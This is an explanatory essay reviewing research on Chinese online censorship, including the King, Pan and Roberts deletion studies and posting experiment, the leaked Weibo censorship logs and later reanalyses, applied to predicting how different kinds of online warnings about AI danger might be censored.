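# What Research on Chinese Censorship Predicts About Online Warnings of AI Danger

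## How censorship works online in China, and five kinds of AI warning

State regulators, the companies that run websites and apps, and the people who write for them all take part in online censorship in China. Its targets range from the 1989 Tiananmen massacre to official cremation statistics, and political scientists have measured it in some detail. Much less is known about how it affects discussion of a newer subject, the danger of artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who warn of that danger are thinking of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Others have lost a job to a chatbot or think their government is reckless. Censors have no obvious reason to treat all these people the same way.

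### Who sets the rules and who deletes

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main internet regulator, and it directs censorship together with the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. *Mass Line Content Control* (China Media Project, 2020) describes the CAC's content rules of December 2019, which set out what the state encourages people to post and what it will not accept. Newer rules, in force since 1 September 2026, cover creators who publish on several platforms at once. According to Zheng's *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies*, they forbid spreading "speculative information" and "maliciously collecting and rehashing negative information". An official could apply either phrase to almost any gloomy forecast.

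Companies do most of the deleting. The relevant ones here are Weibo, a microblogging site; WeChat, a messaging app on which people and publications also run public accounts; Zhihu, a question-and-answer site; and Bilibili, a video site. Their duty comes from the Cybersecurity Law, whose amended text took effect in January 2026 and is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Under Article 49, a platform that discovers a banned post must stop its transmission, delete it or otherwise dispose of it, keep a record and report the matter to the authorities. A platform that fails to do so risks a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. In the gravest cases, the authorities can fine the platform up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), close the site, and fine the managers responsible up to a million yuan each. Article 26 requires platforms to collect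 users' real identities, so the company can identify an author who is anonymous to readers. Article 52 provides for blocking material from abroad. The Great Firewall, the system that blocks or slows access from mainland China to foreign websites, makes most of what the rest of the world writes about AI hard to reach.

The government does not give companies a full list of forbidden words. In *Service-Level Censorship*, Batke and Edelson point out that keyword lists differ between companies and change over time, which would make little sense if the government supplied them. They also explain why the government might prefer not to supply one. A company with an official list could allow anything not on it and claim it had obeyed, while a nervous company without a list deletes anything that seems close to forbidden. But platforms also have a reason to limit deletions, because they make money from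 lively discussion and lose users if they delete too much.

King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, saw this arrangement from the inside by setting up their own Chinese discussion forum, closed to the public. Automatic review was off by default, but the forum software offered many ways to turn it on, such as by keyword, user, internet address or hour of the day. The software firm's support staff readily explained how to keep the site within the government's requirements, and recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

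Authors and editors do the rest of the censoring before any platform is involved. Newspapers and magazines have long checked articles before publication, while online writing mostly faced punishment afterwards, but ChinaFile's *‘Personal Media’ in China Takes a Hit From Pre-Publication Censorship* (2015) found that this difference was already fading. An author or editor self-censors when they leave something out because they expect trouble, without being ordered to.

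### The path of a post

Suppose an office worker writes on Weibo that her firm has replaced her team with a chatbot. Before anyone else sees the post, the platform's software compares it with keyword lists. Some terms are enough to stop a post, and others matter only in combination. Batke and Edelson quote a censor at a large search engine, interviewed in 2024, who gave the example of "concentration camp", which triggers the filter only when "Xinjiang" appears beside it. Users have long tried to get past the filters by swapping Chinese words that sound alike, but this works less well than it did. By 2021 both Baidu, the search company, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, were checking for such swaps.

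Machine learning has since taken over much of the first round of review. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Baidu product that sorts material into high-risk and standard queues and leaves satire, coded speech and anything dependent on context to human reviewers. Companies were still advertising for such reviewers in 2025, seeking "political acumen" and usually offering between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month, below the average wage in the big cities.

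The software may let the worker's post through, or hold it until a person has reviewed it. To measure how often platforms hold posts, King and colleagues wrote 1,200 posts about political news in 2013 and submitted them to 100 Chinese sites. Sixty-six of the sites held at least some of the posts, and together they held 40 per cent of all submissions. Of the held posts, 63 per cent never appeared, so about a quarter of all the posts never reached a reader. The team picked contentious subjects, so the share for everyday posts was probably smaller, and the figures are thirteen years old. Government-run sites also held far more posts than private ones, and the big platforms are private.

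Even if a post appears immediately, a censor may read it and take it down in the following day or so. The search-engine censor said that front-line staff inspect more than 10,000 items a day, which leaves less than three seconds for each over an eight-hour shift. That is too short to weigh an argument about machine intelligence. A reviewer at that pace can hardly do more than notice a name, a place or an angry tone, so the decision probably depends a lot on such surface features.

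Platforms can also censor posts without deleting them. Since 2012 Weibo has sometimes shown an author her own post as if it had gone up normally while hiding it from everyone else. In search, a "hard" block returns no results for a phrase, and a "soft" block returns only results from approved sources. Citizen Lab's *Tracing the Path of a Censored Weibo Post* (2014) records a notice telling users that laws and policies did not allow the results to appear, but some search engines began to drop the notice in 2016. Platforms can also make a post less visible by ranking it low in search results or keeping it out of recommended feeds. Ryan and colleagues describe this as routine, though they rely partly on what the companies say about their own products, and Batke and Edelson caution that no one has rigorously documented the hiding of whole accounts.

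Private messages also pass through filters. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living very long lives. Law (2026) recounts in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that a WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The joke appeared on the sender's desktop, disappeared from his phone and never reached the colleague.

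How far a post spreads affects all of this. Platforms report some users to the authorities, and in 2021 research cited by Batke and Edelson, Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller found that influence and the number of reposts mattered more than subject matter in choosing which users to report. A celebrity who copies the office worker's post word for word therefore runs a greater risk than she does with her sixty followers.

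### Fear, friction and flooding

The political scientist Margaret Roberts sorts these methods by how they act on people, and her terms have become standard. Fear is censorship by threat of punishment, and it works only if people know about the threat. Friction makes information slower, more expensive or harder to reach without forbidding it outright. Flooding means publishing large amounts of other material, which distracts from the unwanted information or dilutes it.

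*Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts 2014) uses Google as an example of friction. After the company stopped filtering its Chinese search results in 2010, the government let through only about a quarter of requests to Gmail and to Google's social network. Most of the young Gmail users Roberts interviewed that summer had moved to Chinese services, and many did not know that the government had caused the delays. Those who did know sometimes stayed with Google out of defiance. Roberts told The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, that because visible censorship can provoke defiance, the Chinese authorities aim fear mainly at journalists, activists and other influential people and use less visible methods on the wider public.

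Porous censorship keeps most people away from censored information, though a determined person can get around it. In an interview with Chen (*Molly Roberts on Censored*, 2020), Roberts described it as "a tax on information" rather than a ban. Most people are busy and not very interested in politics, so a small obstacle is enough to deter them.

### Five kinds of AI warning

AI danger is not itself a forbidden subject in China, and Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risk. The CAC's campaigns against the misuse of AI are not aimed at people who worry about it. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), an official notice on one such campaign, reports more than 5.61 million items removed and 49,000 accounts penalised, and lists Weibo, Tencent, Bilibili and Zhihu among the platforms that improved their detection.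 The campaign dealt with things people make with AI: faked disaster footage, face-swapped celebrities, disturbing cartoons for children and vulgar remakes of classic novels. Its total therefore can't be used to count deleted AI warnings. At most, the campaign might cover a warning that came with invented footage of a catastrophe, since the notice criticises accounts that stirred up panic.

How risky it is to post a warning probably depends on whom the writer blames and what the writer asks readers to do. The five kinds of warning below are grouped by these two factors. The example posts are invented.

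1. Abstract warnings of superintelligence or extinction: "Once a machine can outthink all of us together, we may not get a second try."
2. Warnings aimed at foreign companies or governments: "Silicon Valley is gambling with eight billion lives to please its shareholders."
3. Complaints about harm to jobs or from products: "They trained the system on my drawings, and in March they let me go."
4. Criticism of Chinese AI policy, or naming the Communist Party as a danger: "The Party is rushing out machines it cannot control, and nobody may tell it to stop."
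5. Calls to gather, strike or protest: "Drivers, meet outside the transport bureau at nine on Monday, and no robotaxi leaves the depot."

Some posts will mix these kinds. If the illustrator in the third example added a sentence about the ministry that subsidised the system, her post would become the fourth kind, and adding a time and a place would make it the fifth. An extinction warning that ends with the question of why Beijing allows the research is no longer abstract. A mixed post is best classed by the part most likely to alarm a censor, because platforms usually remove the whole post rather than a single sentence.

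The law does not settle which of the five kinds of warning should remain readable, or to how many people. Article 13 forbids inciting subversion, which might cover the fourth kind and perhaps the fifth, but it also forbids false information that disrupts economic or social order, and a hostile reader could find that in any of the five. Predictions therefore have to rest on what censors actually do. In the best-known research, King and colleagues found that censors remove posts for their collective action potential, the likelihood that the post or the event it discusses will bring people together outside state control, whatever the post's attitude to the government. If this finding is right, calls to protest should disappear, but the fourth kind of warning should often stay up, even though it is rude. The research therefore supports only part of the common guess that talk of superintelligence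 survives while criticism of policy and calls to protest are removed.

### Deleted, hard to find, never written

"Censored" can describe three different outcomes, which leave different traces. One is deletion, where a researcher who copied the post in time can show that it is gone. Posts that a platform holds for review and never releases belong in the same category, although a researcher who collects only public posts will miss them.

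A post that is hard to find is still online. Someone with the link can open it and correctly conclude that the platform tolerates it, but only a few dozen people may come across it without the link, even on a site with hundreds of millions of users. Low readership alone doesn't prove friction, since most posts on any platform go unread even without censorship. To show friction, a researcher needs a comparison, such as similar posts on a harmless subject or the same search on a different service.

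The last group is the posts that nobody wrote. *How to Get Censored on China’s Twitter*, from ProPublica, describes a Weibo user who received a message from people who claimed to know everything about him and his family and told him to take down a post. He deleted it, and has not named a particular official in a post since. A dataset could include that deletion but not the posts he would otherwise have written, so a count of removals on his account would suggest that the censors now leave him alone.

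Anyone who searches Weibo for AI warnings therefore risks survivorship bias, the error of judging everything that was written from the posts that remain online. If the results include many posts about superintelligence but no criticism of Chinese AI policy, platforms may have deleted the criticism or made it hard to find, or people may have decided not to write it. It may also be that few people in China had such criticism to make.

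## Deletion records and posting experiments: censorship of collective action

To avoid survivorship bias, a researcher has to copy posts before the censors read them. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) used software that downloaded new posts from 1,382 Chinese websites and later checked which had disappeared.

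They wanted to test two theories of the censors' goals. Under what they call the state critique theory, censors remove complaints about the government, its leaders and its policies so that the remaining posts make those in power look good. Under the theory of collective action potential, a post's attitude to the government makes no difference to whether censors remove it. Earlier scholars had failed to separate the two, probably because people who protest are usually criticising someone as well. The theories differ only on less common posts, those that criticise the government when nobody is protesting or praise it when somebody is.

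### Copying posts before the censors reach them

The main data are posts from blogs and discussion forums in the first half of 2011. Of these, 59 per cent came from the blog platform of Sina, the company behind Weibo, and the rest came from a long list of smaller sites, many of them local. The team left short-message services such as Weibo to other researchers.

They chose 85 topics and defined each by a set of keywords. Some topics were highly sensitive politically, such as the dissident artist Ai Weiwei. Others were moderately sensitive, such as the one-child policy, or harmless, such as a popular online game. The search produced 3,674,698 posts, and the team analyzed a random sample of 127,283 more closely. Later rounds brought the total to more than 11 million posts.

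Computers around the world revisited each post repeatedly. Censored pages carried notices, which made deletions easy to tell from technical faults. To find out how fast the censors worked, the team followed posts on three subjects, including a crash on the Shanghai subway, almost continuously for nine days. Most deletions came within 24 hours of posting, but a few came after more than five days.

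Censors removed about 13 per cent of all posts. A topic's sensitivity was a poor guide to its deletion rate, which was 24 per cent for highly sensitive topics, 17 per cent for moderately sensitive ones and 16 per cent for harmless ones. Censors treated tennis players and talent shows almost the same as the one-child policy, which suggests that they did not choose posts mainly by subject.

### Volume bursts and censorship magnitude

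Interest in a topic stays low for weeks, and then an event sets off a volume burst, a sudden rise in the number of posts. To find the bursts, King and colleagues used a statistical method that picks out unusual days in the daily number of posts on each topic over the six months. A simple rule that picked days more than three standard deviations (the usual measure of how much a number varies) above the rest would have selected almost the same periods. They found 87 bursts across 67 of the 85 topics.

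The team then read the posts in each burst, identified the event that had caused it and put the event into one of five groups: collective action potential, criticism of the censors, pornography, government policy, or other news. An event had collective action potential if it met at least one of three conditions:

- it involved a protest or an organised crowd outside the internet;
- it concerned people who had organised or incited such action before;
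- it touched on nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protest before.

Two people familiar with Chinese politics applied these rules independently and agreed on 86 of the 87 events. They disagreed about an incident in which students threw shoes and eggs at Fang Binxing, the architect of the Great Firewall. The incident was a protest against censorship, but it also involved several people acting together.

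The rules classify events, and the authors think censors do too. A censor who had to judge whether each post might stir up a crowd would work slowly and often disagree with colleagues. It is much easier to decide once that an event is dangerous and then remove every post about it, which even a reviewer with less than three seconds per item could do.

Censorship magnitude is the percentage of a topic's posts that censors delete during a burst minus the percentage they delete at other times. For example, a topic might have 2,500 posts over six months, 500 of them written during a burst. The counts below are invented, but the percentages match typical results from the study.

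| Period | Posts | Deleted | Share deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the burst | 500 | 155 | 31% |
| Rest of the six months | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |

The censorship magnitude is 31 − 4 = 27 percentage points. If censors had deleted only 15 of the 500 posts in the burst, or 3 per cent, the magnitude would have been −1 percentage point.

The average magnitude was 27 points for events with collective action potential, −1 for policy events and −4 for other news. Outside bursts, censors usually deleted 3 to 5 per cent of posts, so they deleted little of the discussion of most news and policy, even during bursts. Heavy traffic is unlikely to explain the 27 points, because censors have more to read during a burst and less time to read it.

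All the events with collective action potential had a positive magnitude. Protests in Inner Mongolia after a coal truck killed a Mongol herder, riots by migrant workers in Zengcheng, and Ai Weiwei's arrest had some of the highest magnitudes. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* reports that King attributed the jump after the arrest to the potential for protests. Censors were more lenient toward complaints about ethnic stereotypes in the film *Kung Fu Panda 2*, which counted as collective action under the rules but were unlikely to lead to much action.

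Chen Fei, an environmental activist, had founded a group with more than 400 registered members and had the support of the central government. Even so, when people on a local site in Wenzhou backed a lottery he supported to pay for environmental protection, censors removed all their posts. King and colleagues think his record as an organiser was the likely reason.

Deletion rates sometimes changed before the public knew of an event. On the day Ai Weiwei was arrested, censors deleted more than twice the share of posts about him that the earlier trend predicted, and the rise had begun days earlier. Before a surprise agreement between China and Vietnam over the South China Sea, deletion of posts about the dispute fell sharply. Censors may have received instructions in advance, but the researchers looked for the pattern after the fact and had only three cases.

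### Praise deleted along with criticism

To compare the two theories directly, the team had to know whether censors deleted critical posts more often than supportive ones. Native Chinese speakers sorted a small set of posts by hand, and software used these examples to estimate how common each attitude was among the deleted posts and among the survivors. Bayes' theorem, a rule for reversing conditional probabilities, then gives the deletion rate for critical posts:

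P(deleted | critical) = P(critical | deleted) × P(deleted) / P(critical)

Suppose people write 500 posts about a protest and censors delete 400. If 30 per cent of both the deleted and the remaining posts are critical, the censors have deleted 120 critical posts and left 30. They have therefore deleted 80 per cent of the critical posts, the same share as of all posts. If they were targeting criticism, it would be less common in the remaining posts than in the deleted ones.

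The team applied this method to Ai Weiwei's arrest, the protests in Inner Mongolia, and bombings in Fuzhou by a man angry about housing demolition. Censors deleted about 80 per cent of the posts on these events, and the rate was no higher for critical posts than for supportive ones in any of the three cases. They deleted about 10 per cent of the posts on the one-child policy, corruption policy and rising food prices, again with little difference between critics and supporters. A random sample from all the bursts showed the same pattern.

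Some of the surviving posts were extremely harsh. One blogger wrote that the government of Yulin, a city in Shaanxi province, "trades dignity for power" and that its officials all had mistresses. Another wrote that the Communist Party had broken its promise of democracy, referred to Tiananmen, and called the Party's talk of internal democracy an excuse for one-party rule. But censors deleted a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government for protecting people whose homes it demolished.

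### The salt rumour

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami badly damaged Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant. Word spread in China, possibly by text message, that a radioactive cloud was coming, and shoppers emptied grocery stores of iodised salt. They believed that eating the salt would protect them from radiation and that the accident would contaminate China's sea salt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan radiation fears spark panic salt-buying in China* (2011). China Daily (2011), a state newspaper, reported that the panic stretched from Zhejiang on the east coast to Xinjiang in the far north-west, and that salt cost five or ten times the usual price in some cities.

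Annie Lab (2023), a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, quotes the World Health Organization's advice that iodised table salt does not protect against radioactive iodine and is dangerous in large amounts. China's health ministry warned in 2011 that a person would have to eat three kilograms of salt at once to get any protection.

King and colleagues found that the rush to buy salt had one of the highest censorship magnitudes in their data. The rumour behind it did not criticise the government or any official, but it had sent crowds to the shops on the word of someone other than the government. Censors protecting only the state's reputation would have had little reason to remove it.

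Censors may instead have removed the rumour because it was false and was causing shortages. The authorities were certainly trying to stop it. *Radiation fears prompt panic buying of salt* (Wang and Li, 2011) reports that China's main economic planning agency sent an urgent notice telling local price officials to counter rumours of shortages. King and colleagues point out that salt rumours were much more likely to disappear from local websites than from national ones. The rumour was equally false on both, but a local site can send a whole town to the same few shops. However, local officials are also held responsible for empty shelves, so the comparison does not fully separate fear of crowds from fear of shortages. On either explanation, censors heavily deleted unpolitical talk that was prompting crowds to act.

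The case is also an unusual example of collective action, because panic buyers don't organise and most of them would probably have preferred fewer other buyers. The paper defines collective action broadly, as several people pursuing goals under the control or encouragement of someone outside government, and a rush to buy salt fits that definition.

### Pornography and criticism of the censors

King and colleagues report two exceptions to their theory. Censors deleted pornography and criticism of censorship at high rates throughout the six months, whether or not there was a burst. The leadership says it bans pornography to protect public morality and the health of young people. King and colleagues found the second exception more striking, because censors let people criticise every political leader and policy, but not the censors or their work.

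Censorship magnitude does not reflect a steady deletion rate. If censors removed 60 per cent of posts on a topic every day, including during bursts, the topic's magnitude would be zero. Unless the deletion rate outside bursts is also low, a low magnitude does not mean that people can speak freely about a topic.

### Random assignment on 100 sites

A more serious weakness of the 2013 study was that its software could copy only posts that had appeared online. If filters had already stopped the harshest criticism, the remaining critical posts might survive as often as the friendly ones, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that censors tolerate criticism. Posts about protests may also differ from posts about policy in who writes them, how they are worded or which sites they appear on, and any of these differences might affect deletion.

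To deal with both problems, King and colleagues wrote their own posts for the 2014 study in *Science*. They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites. These were 97 of the leading blog sites, which carried 87 per cent of the country's blog posts, and three short-message services, one of them Weibo. The government ran 20 of the sites, state-owned companies ran 25 and private firms ran 55.

The team posted in three rounds between April and July 2013. At the start of each round they searched the news for events that people were already discussing widely, and chose two policy events for every event with collective action potential. They ended up with four of the latter:

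- the funeral of a young mother who had set herself on fire in protest at Chinese policy in Tibet, which drew protesters;
- a revolt in the village of Panxu, where residents angry about land taken for a golf course smashed police cars and seized the local Party secretary;
- a music album by Ai Weiwei about his imprisonment;
- a clash between Uyghurs and police in Xinjiang in which 24 people died.

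The eight policy events included a tax on rents, fines for driving through yellow lights, and an investigation of the vice governor of Sichuan province. Native speakers wrote posts for and against the government about each event, modeling them on real posts, including some that censors had deleted. The same people wrote every type of post and used the same keywords in each. Each post was unique and 100 to 200 characters long.

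Each account submitted two posts in a round. It either supported the government on a collective action event and criticised it on a policy event, or did the reverse, so no account contradicted itself on a single event. The team randomly assigned which pair an account received, which post came first and which events the posts were about. Any systematic difference in deletion would therefore have to come from the posts' topic or the side they took, not from the kind of person or site that usually discusses that topic. The team also knew about every post it had submitted, including those that never appeared.

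Writing about a collective action event rather than a policy event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether the post supported or criticized the government made almost no difference. Censors deleted supportive posts slightly more often for six of the twelve events and critical posts slightly more often for the other six. For all but one event, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

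The team had only about 100 posts on each protest and about 75 on each policy event, half supporting the government and half criticizing it. A comparison within a single event could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points. The results across all twelve events are better evidence, because they split evenly in direction, and a general penalty for criticism should have pushed most of them the same way. The experiment rules out a large penalty for criticism on the subjects it covered, but perhaps not a small one.

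### What keyword screening achieved

Most of the posts that sites held for review never appeared, but this screening accounted for an estimated 0.3 percentage points of the extra censorship of collective action events, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The software stopped posts about policy almost as often as posts about protests, and the people who read the posts afterwards distinguished between the two.

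To identify the filters' keywords, the team compared the words in held posts with those in posts that appeared immediately. The words most typical of held posts included "masses", "government", "incident", "terror", "law" and "go on the streets". The team later found a list from April 2013 that a software firm supplied to its customers. It contained all the keywords the team had identified that related to events before that date.

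Some of these words might indicate a protest, but the government's supporters use them too. The filters held supportive posts slightly more often than critical ones for nine of the twelve events, though the difference was clear for only two. One reason was the word "corruption", which is part of the Chinese for "anti-corruption". King and colleagues found that it appeared more often in posts praising a new anti-corruption policy than in posts attacking it.

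The team set up its own discussion forum, and the options in the forum software help explain why sites under the same political authorities filter so differently. An operator could select posts for review by keyword, by the user's last login, by payments, or by points earned for activity on the site, and could delete posts in bulk by date or length. The team used the software firm's advice on how many censors to hire to estimate that companies across China employed between 50,000 and 75,000 of them.

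Government sites used these filters most, and the authors think the reason is job security. An official who lets a call to protest through can lose their job immediately, while the government usually cannot directly dismiss an employee of a private company. Even a filter that often stops the wrong posts gives the official some protection.

### Posts near the boundary

The team also tested subjects that resemble collective action but don't meet their definition of it. One was Hong Kong's annual protest march on 1 July, which in 2013 drew 30,000 people by the police count and 430,000 by the organisers'. Another was the women's rights advocate Ye Haiyan's protest against child abuse. She held up a sign outside a school whose principal was under investigation for taking six girls to a hotel, and many internet users posted photographs of themselves with similar signs. Posts on either subject were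 not measurably more likely to be deleted than posts about ordinary policy. This suggests that censors worried mainly about crowds on the streets of mainland China.

Posts about corruption among officials were no more likely to be censored either, even though they named particular leaders. To study criticism of Xi Jinping himself, King and colleagues went back to copying other people's posts. In December 2013 Xi queued at a steamed bun shop in Beijing, setting off a burst of discussion that moved on to house prices, censorship and the absence of elections. The team collected 82,280 posts and estimated that censors deleted 18 per cent of those critical of Xi, 14 per cent of those supporting him and 21 per cent of those that only described the visit. The first two figures are too close to show a real difference.

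This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because filters may have stopped the worst insults before the team could copy them. A lunch is also a fairly mild subject for criticism of a head of state.

Highly sensitive names did not lead to high deletion rates when no protest was involved. A woman's story about rejecting her true love to marry a man with a view of the Potala Palace in Tibet went viral, and censors removed 12 per cent of the posts in that burst. They removed 10 per cent of posts in a burst of jokes about a government office in Xinjiang with a 54-character name, and 6 per cent of posts about artists, including Ai Weiwei, and their cats.

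### Why a government might leave criticism online

The proposed explanation is that the central leadership, to stay in power, has to keep people content enough not to rebel, and it depends on local officials to do much of this work. Those officials have a strong incentive to hide their failures. If residents can complain online about a corrupt mayor, the leadership can learn about him and replace him with someone better at keeping the peace. This makes the leadership look responsive, which may do more to prevent unrest than flattering news would.

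Unlike complaints, a crowd directed by someone outside the state threatens the leadership because it is a separate centre of power, even if people gathered to support an official policy. The researchers describe Chinese people online as "individually free but collectively in chains".

*Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship* (King 2014), a set of slides for a talk, sets this out as costs and benefits. King lists stopping collective action as a huge benefit to the government at no cost. He lists stopping criticism as a huge cost, presumably the lost information, with a question mark for the benefit. *Social Media and China*, a draft of a later study by King and colleagues on posts fabricated for the government, repeats the point that criticism helps the central government manage local leaders.

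The explanation fits the results, but neither study tested it directly. Deletion records show what censors remove, and the motive is inferred from that. The companies might also tolerate criticism partly because lively discussion is good for business. The authors say there is no evidence showing whether someone in government designed the rule or it emerged from the work of many separate censors.

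### The limits of the data

The main data for both studies come from a few months of 2011 and 2013. In the first half of 2011, the Arab Spring protests brought down governments in Tunisia and Egypt, which may have made Chinese officials unusually nervous about crowds. Censors may have become less tolerant of criticism since then. Some researchers cite records leaked from inside a company to dispute that censors were so tolerant even at the time.

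The platforms have also changed since the two studies, which covered mostly blogs and local forums. The experiment included Weibo among its 100 sites but did not test WeChat's public accounts or private messages. Its accounts were new and had no known owner, so the results are weak evidence of how censors treat a well-known writer. Both studies measured whether posts appeared and stayed online, not how easily readers could find them. Neither could count the posts that people were too frightened to write, which King and colleagues consider one of the most important gaps.

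Most importantly for calls to protest, both studies tested posts about events that were already attracting wide attention. Most of these posts reported or commented on an event without asking anyone to join in. Neither study claims that censors remove every post that could lead to collective action, since almost any grievance might. A lone user who proposes a strike to sixty followers creates no volume burst. A keyword filter might hold her post, or a censor might recognise it at once as a call to gather, but neither study measured how often that happens.

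## Leaked logs and reanalyses: when criticism alone is removed

Deletion records don't show what managers told censors to do. Some of those instructions became public after an employee of Weibo's censorship department, who considered the work "maleficent", collected several hundred pages of internal orders and gave them to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom group. These logs and several studies of other data suggest that censors sometimes remove criticism even when nobody is organising anything, though the studies' findings differ on when this happens.

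### Inside Weibo's censorship department

CPJ's *The business of censorship* (2016) describes the logs, which contain most of the department's orders from April 2011 to late 2014. Each log holds the instructions for one shift of a team of about 150 censors. A government relations specialist at Sina, Weibo's parent company, received demands from officials through messaging apps and passed them to the managers. According to the former employee, even the Ministry of Agriculture could demand the removal of posts. The managers chose how to handle each post, and did not order the censors to hide it if stopping people from sharing it was enough.

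Sina declined to verify the documents. RFA's *Former Chinese Censor Calls on Social Media Users to Stand Up* reports that at least three Weibo employees vouched for logs that a former censor named Liu had published. Those logs may be the same documents.

The orders from January 2013 show which criticism managers wanted removed and which they would tolerate. Journalists at Southern Weekly, a newspaper in Guangdong, had discovered that someone had rewritten their New Year editorial to praise the Communist Party. They blamed Tuo Zhen, the province's propaganda chief, and used Weibo to demand his resignation. Some went on strike, and a couple of hundred supporters gathered outside the newspaper's offices. On 3 January managers told the censors to concentrate on posts attacking Tuo and to remove calls for his resignation, but to leave "ordinary negative posts" alone. Four days later they told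 the censors mainly to stop posts from being shared. They warned them not to "overkill" and to hide only "extreme posts" that attacked the Party or its leaders or called for protests.

Much of this fits the theory of collective action potential, since ordinary complaints stayed up while calls to protest were removed. But the managers put attacks on the Party in the same category as calls to protest. A defender of the theory could reply that this was a real protest and that Tuo was himself a censor. King and colleagues had already found that criticism of censors was removed, although other criticism was generally tolerated.

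An order from 13 June 2011 is harder to reconcile with King and colleagues' results. It concerns a clash between street vendors and security guards in Guangzhou, apparently the same unrest as the Zengcheng riots in the 2013 study. Managers told the censors to leave up official reports, calls for peace and stories of police bravery, but to remove claims that the government had fired first and rumours that a pregnant woman had died. King and colleagues found no such preference for praise, but they did not check for one in posts about Zengcheng, and their main data did not include Weibo, so both findings may be correct. Still, the log shows that at least one large company sometimes told its censors to take sides.

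### Orders that the company did not carry out

Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, used the leaked documents to check whether Weibo followed government directives. It disobeyed 16 per cent of them, mainly out of concern about being stricter than Tencent, which then ran a rival microblogging service. During the Southern Weekly affair, managers gave the censors a written order not to be stricter than Tencent. Miller also found that the division of authority among many government bodies made disobedience more of a problem. He recovered censored posts from databases of hundreds of millions of Weibo posts to compare how well the censors performed across a range of events.

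King and colleagues think the leadership tolerates the criticism that survives in order to learn about bad local officials. If Miller is right, some of it survives because a company ignored an order to remove it. Criticism that companies leave up for commercial reasons should become rarer when the government raises fines or a competitor disappears, while criticism the leadership wants to allow should continue. Companies already had reason to be careful in the period the logs cover, because Fanfou, an early microblogging site, had been closed for 16 months after its users posted about the 2009 riots in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang.

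King and colleagues took a different view of the companies' freedom, concluding in *A Randomized Experimental Study of Censorship in China*, the working-paper version of their experiment, that sites have a lot of flexibility in "how (but not what) they censor". Weibo did carry out the other 84 per cent of directives. We can't work out the share of posts left up from the share of directives ignored, because one ignored directive might concern a minor scandal and another a subject that millions of people were discussing. The figure also comes from one company more than a decade ago. It shows that a government order did not guarantee deletion, but it can't be used to estimate how much criticism survives today.

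### The author's influence

In *Who not what*, Gallagher and Miller (2021) used the same leak to study which users Weibo reported to the authorities. Of the 8,427 logs in the full set, they analysed those from 2012, coding each for three subjects: the government, corruption among local officials, and collective action. They also recorded whether the instructions treated posts differently based on the author's prominence, the number of reposts, an extreme tone or an attempt to incite people. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to see which of these were associated with an order to report someone.

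The author's prominence was the strongest predictor, followed by an extreme tone. Reposts and incitement also raised the odds, but none of the three subjects made a statistically significant difference. Government manuals on managing public opinion offer a possible reason why officials might concentrate on a few people. According to one manual, 305 users wrote two-thirds of the 7,584 posts that were each reposted more than 500 times during some 30 viral controversies in 2011 and 2012.

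In March 2012 Weibo users were claiming that Yang Lan, a famous television host with a patriotic image, had become an American citizen. Managers gave the order to "directly delete posts of small users, report up big users". The rumour was embarrassing for the Party because it suggested that successful, well-connected people wanted a way out of the country. But it contained no call to action, so this is a clear case of censorship without collective action potential.

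The order also shows a weakness in the argument from influence, because having few followers protected a user from being reported to the government but did not protect the post from censorship. The regression has the same limitation, since it predicts whether Weibo reported a user, not whether it deleted posts. Influence may therefore be a better predictor of which users are reported than of which posts are removed. *User Demographics and Censorship on Sina Weibo* (Kenney, 2021) examined censorship in 226 million posts from 2012 and found that traits such as gender, location and paid account features predicted it poorly. This is only a modest objection, because those traits are weak substitutes for influence.

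Some of the logs point towards a narrower version of the mobilisation theory. When taxi drivers in Hangzhou went on strike in August 2012, managers allowed the news to circulate. Censors were to hide only posts that incited people or appealed to other cities, and to report whoever had first written them. The managers judged individual posts, so a calm report of the strike could stay up, whereas King and colleagues believe that censors judge the event and then remove everything about it.

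Gallagher and Miller also describe Neihan Duanzi, a site for jokes and videos that rarely carried political criticism. Its users began to meet in person and to honk their car horns in code to recognise one another. The government shut the site down in April 2018. The closure is consistent with the government fearing any large group that forms outside its control. It is hard to explain as punishment for criticism, because nobody there was campaigning for anything.

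### Criticism that the state asked for

Chinese authorities sometimes publish a draft policy and invite public comment. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that a significant portion of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with these consultations. Those posts may have been critical because the state had asked for criticism. If so, their survival is weak evidence of how censors treat unsolicited criticism.

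An example with invented numbers shows how combining solicited and unsolicited criticism could mislead researchers. Suppose people write 100 critical posts about policy. Eighty respond to a consultation, and censors delete 4 of them, or 5 per cent. The other 20 are unsolicited, and censors delete 8, or 40 per cent, so unsolicited criticism is eight times as likely to be deleted. The overall deletion rate for criticism is 12 per cent. If censors also delete 12 per cent of supportive posts, a researcher who does not separate the two kinds of criticism will conclude that a post's attitude makes no difference to whether it is deleted.

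Gueorguiev and Malesky reanalysed the aggregate data from the 2013 study, examined censorship directives and worked through a statistical thought experiment. They concluded that the evidence supports "a more conservative version" of the original thesis. This corrects the thesis but does not refute it, because they did not show that censors remove most unsolicited criticism.

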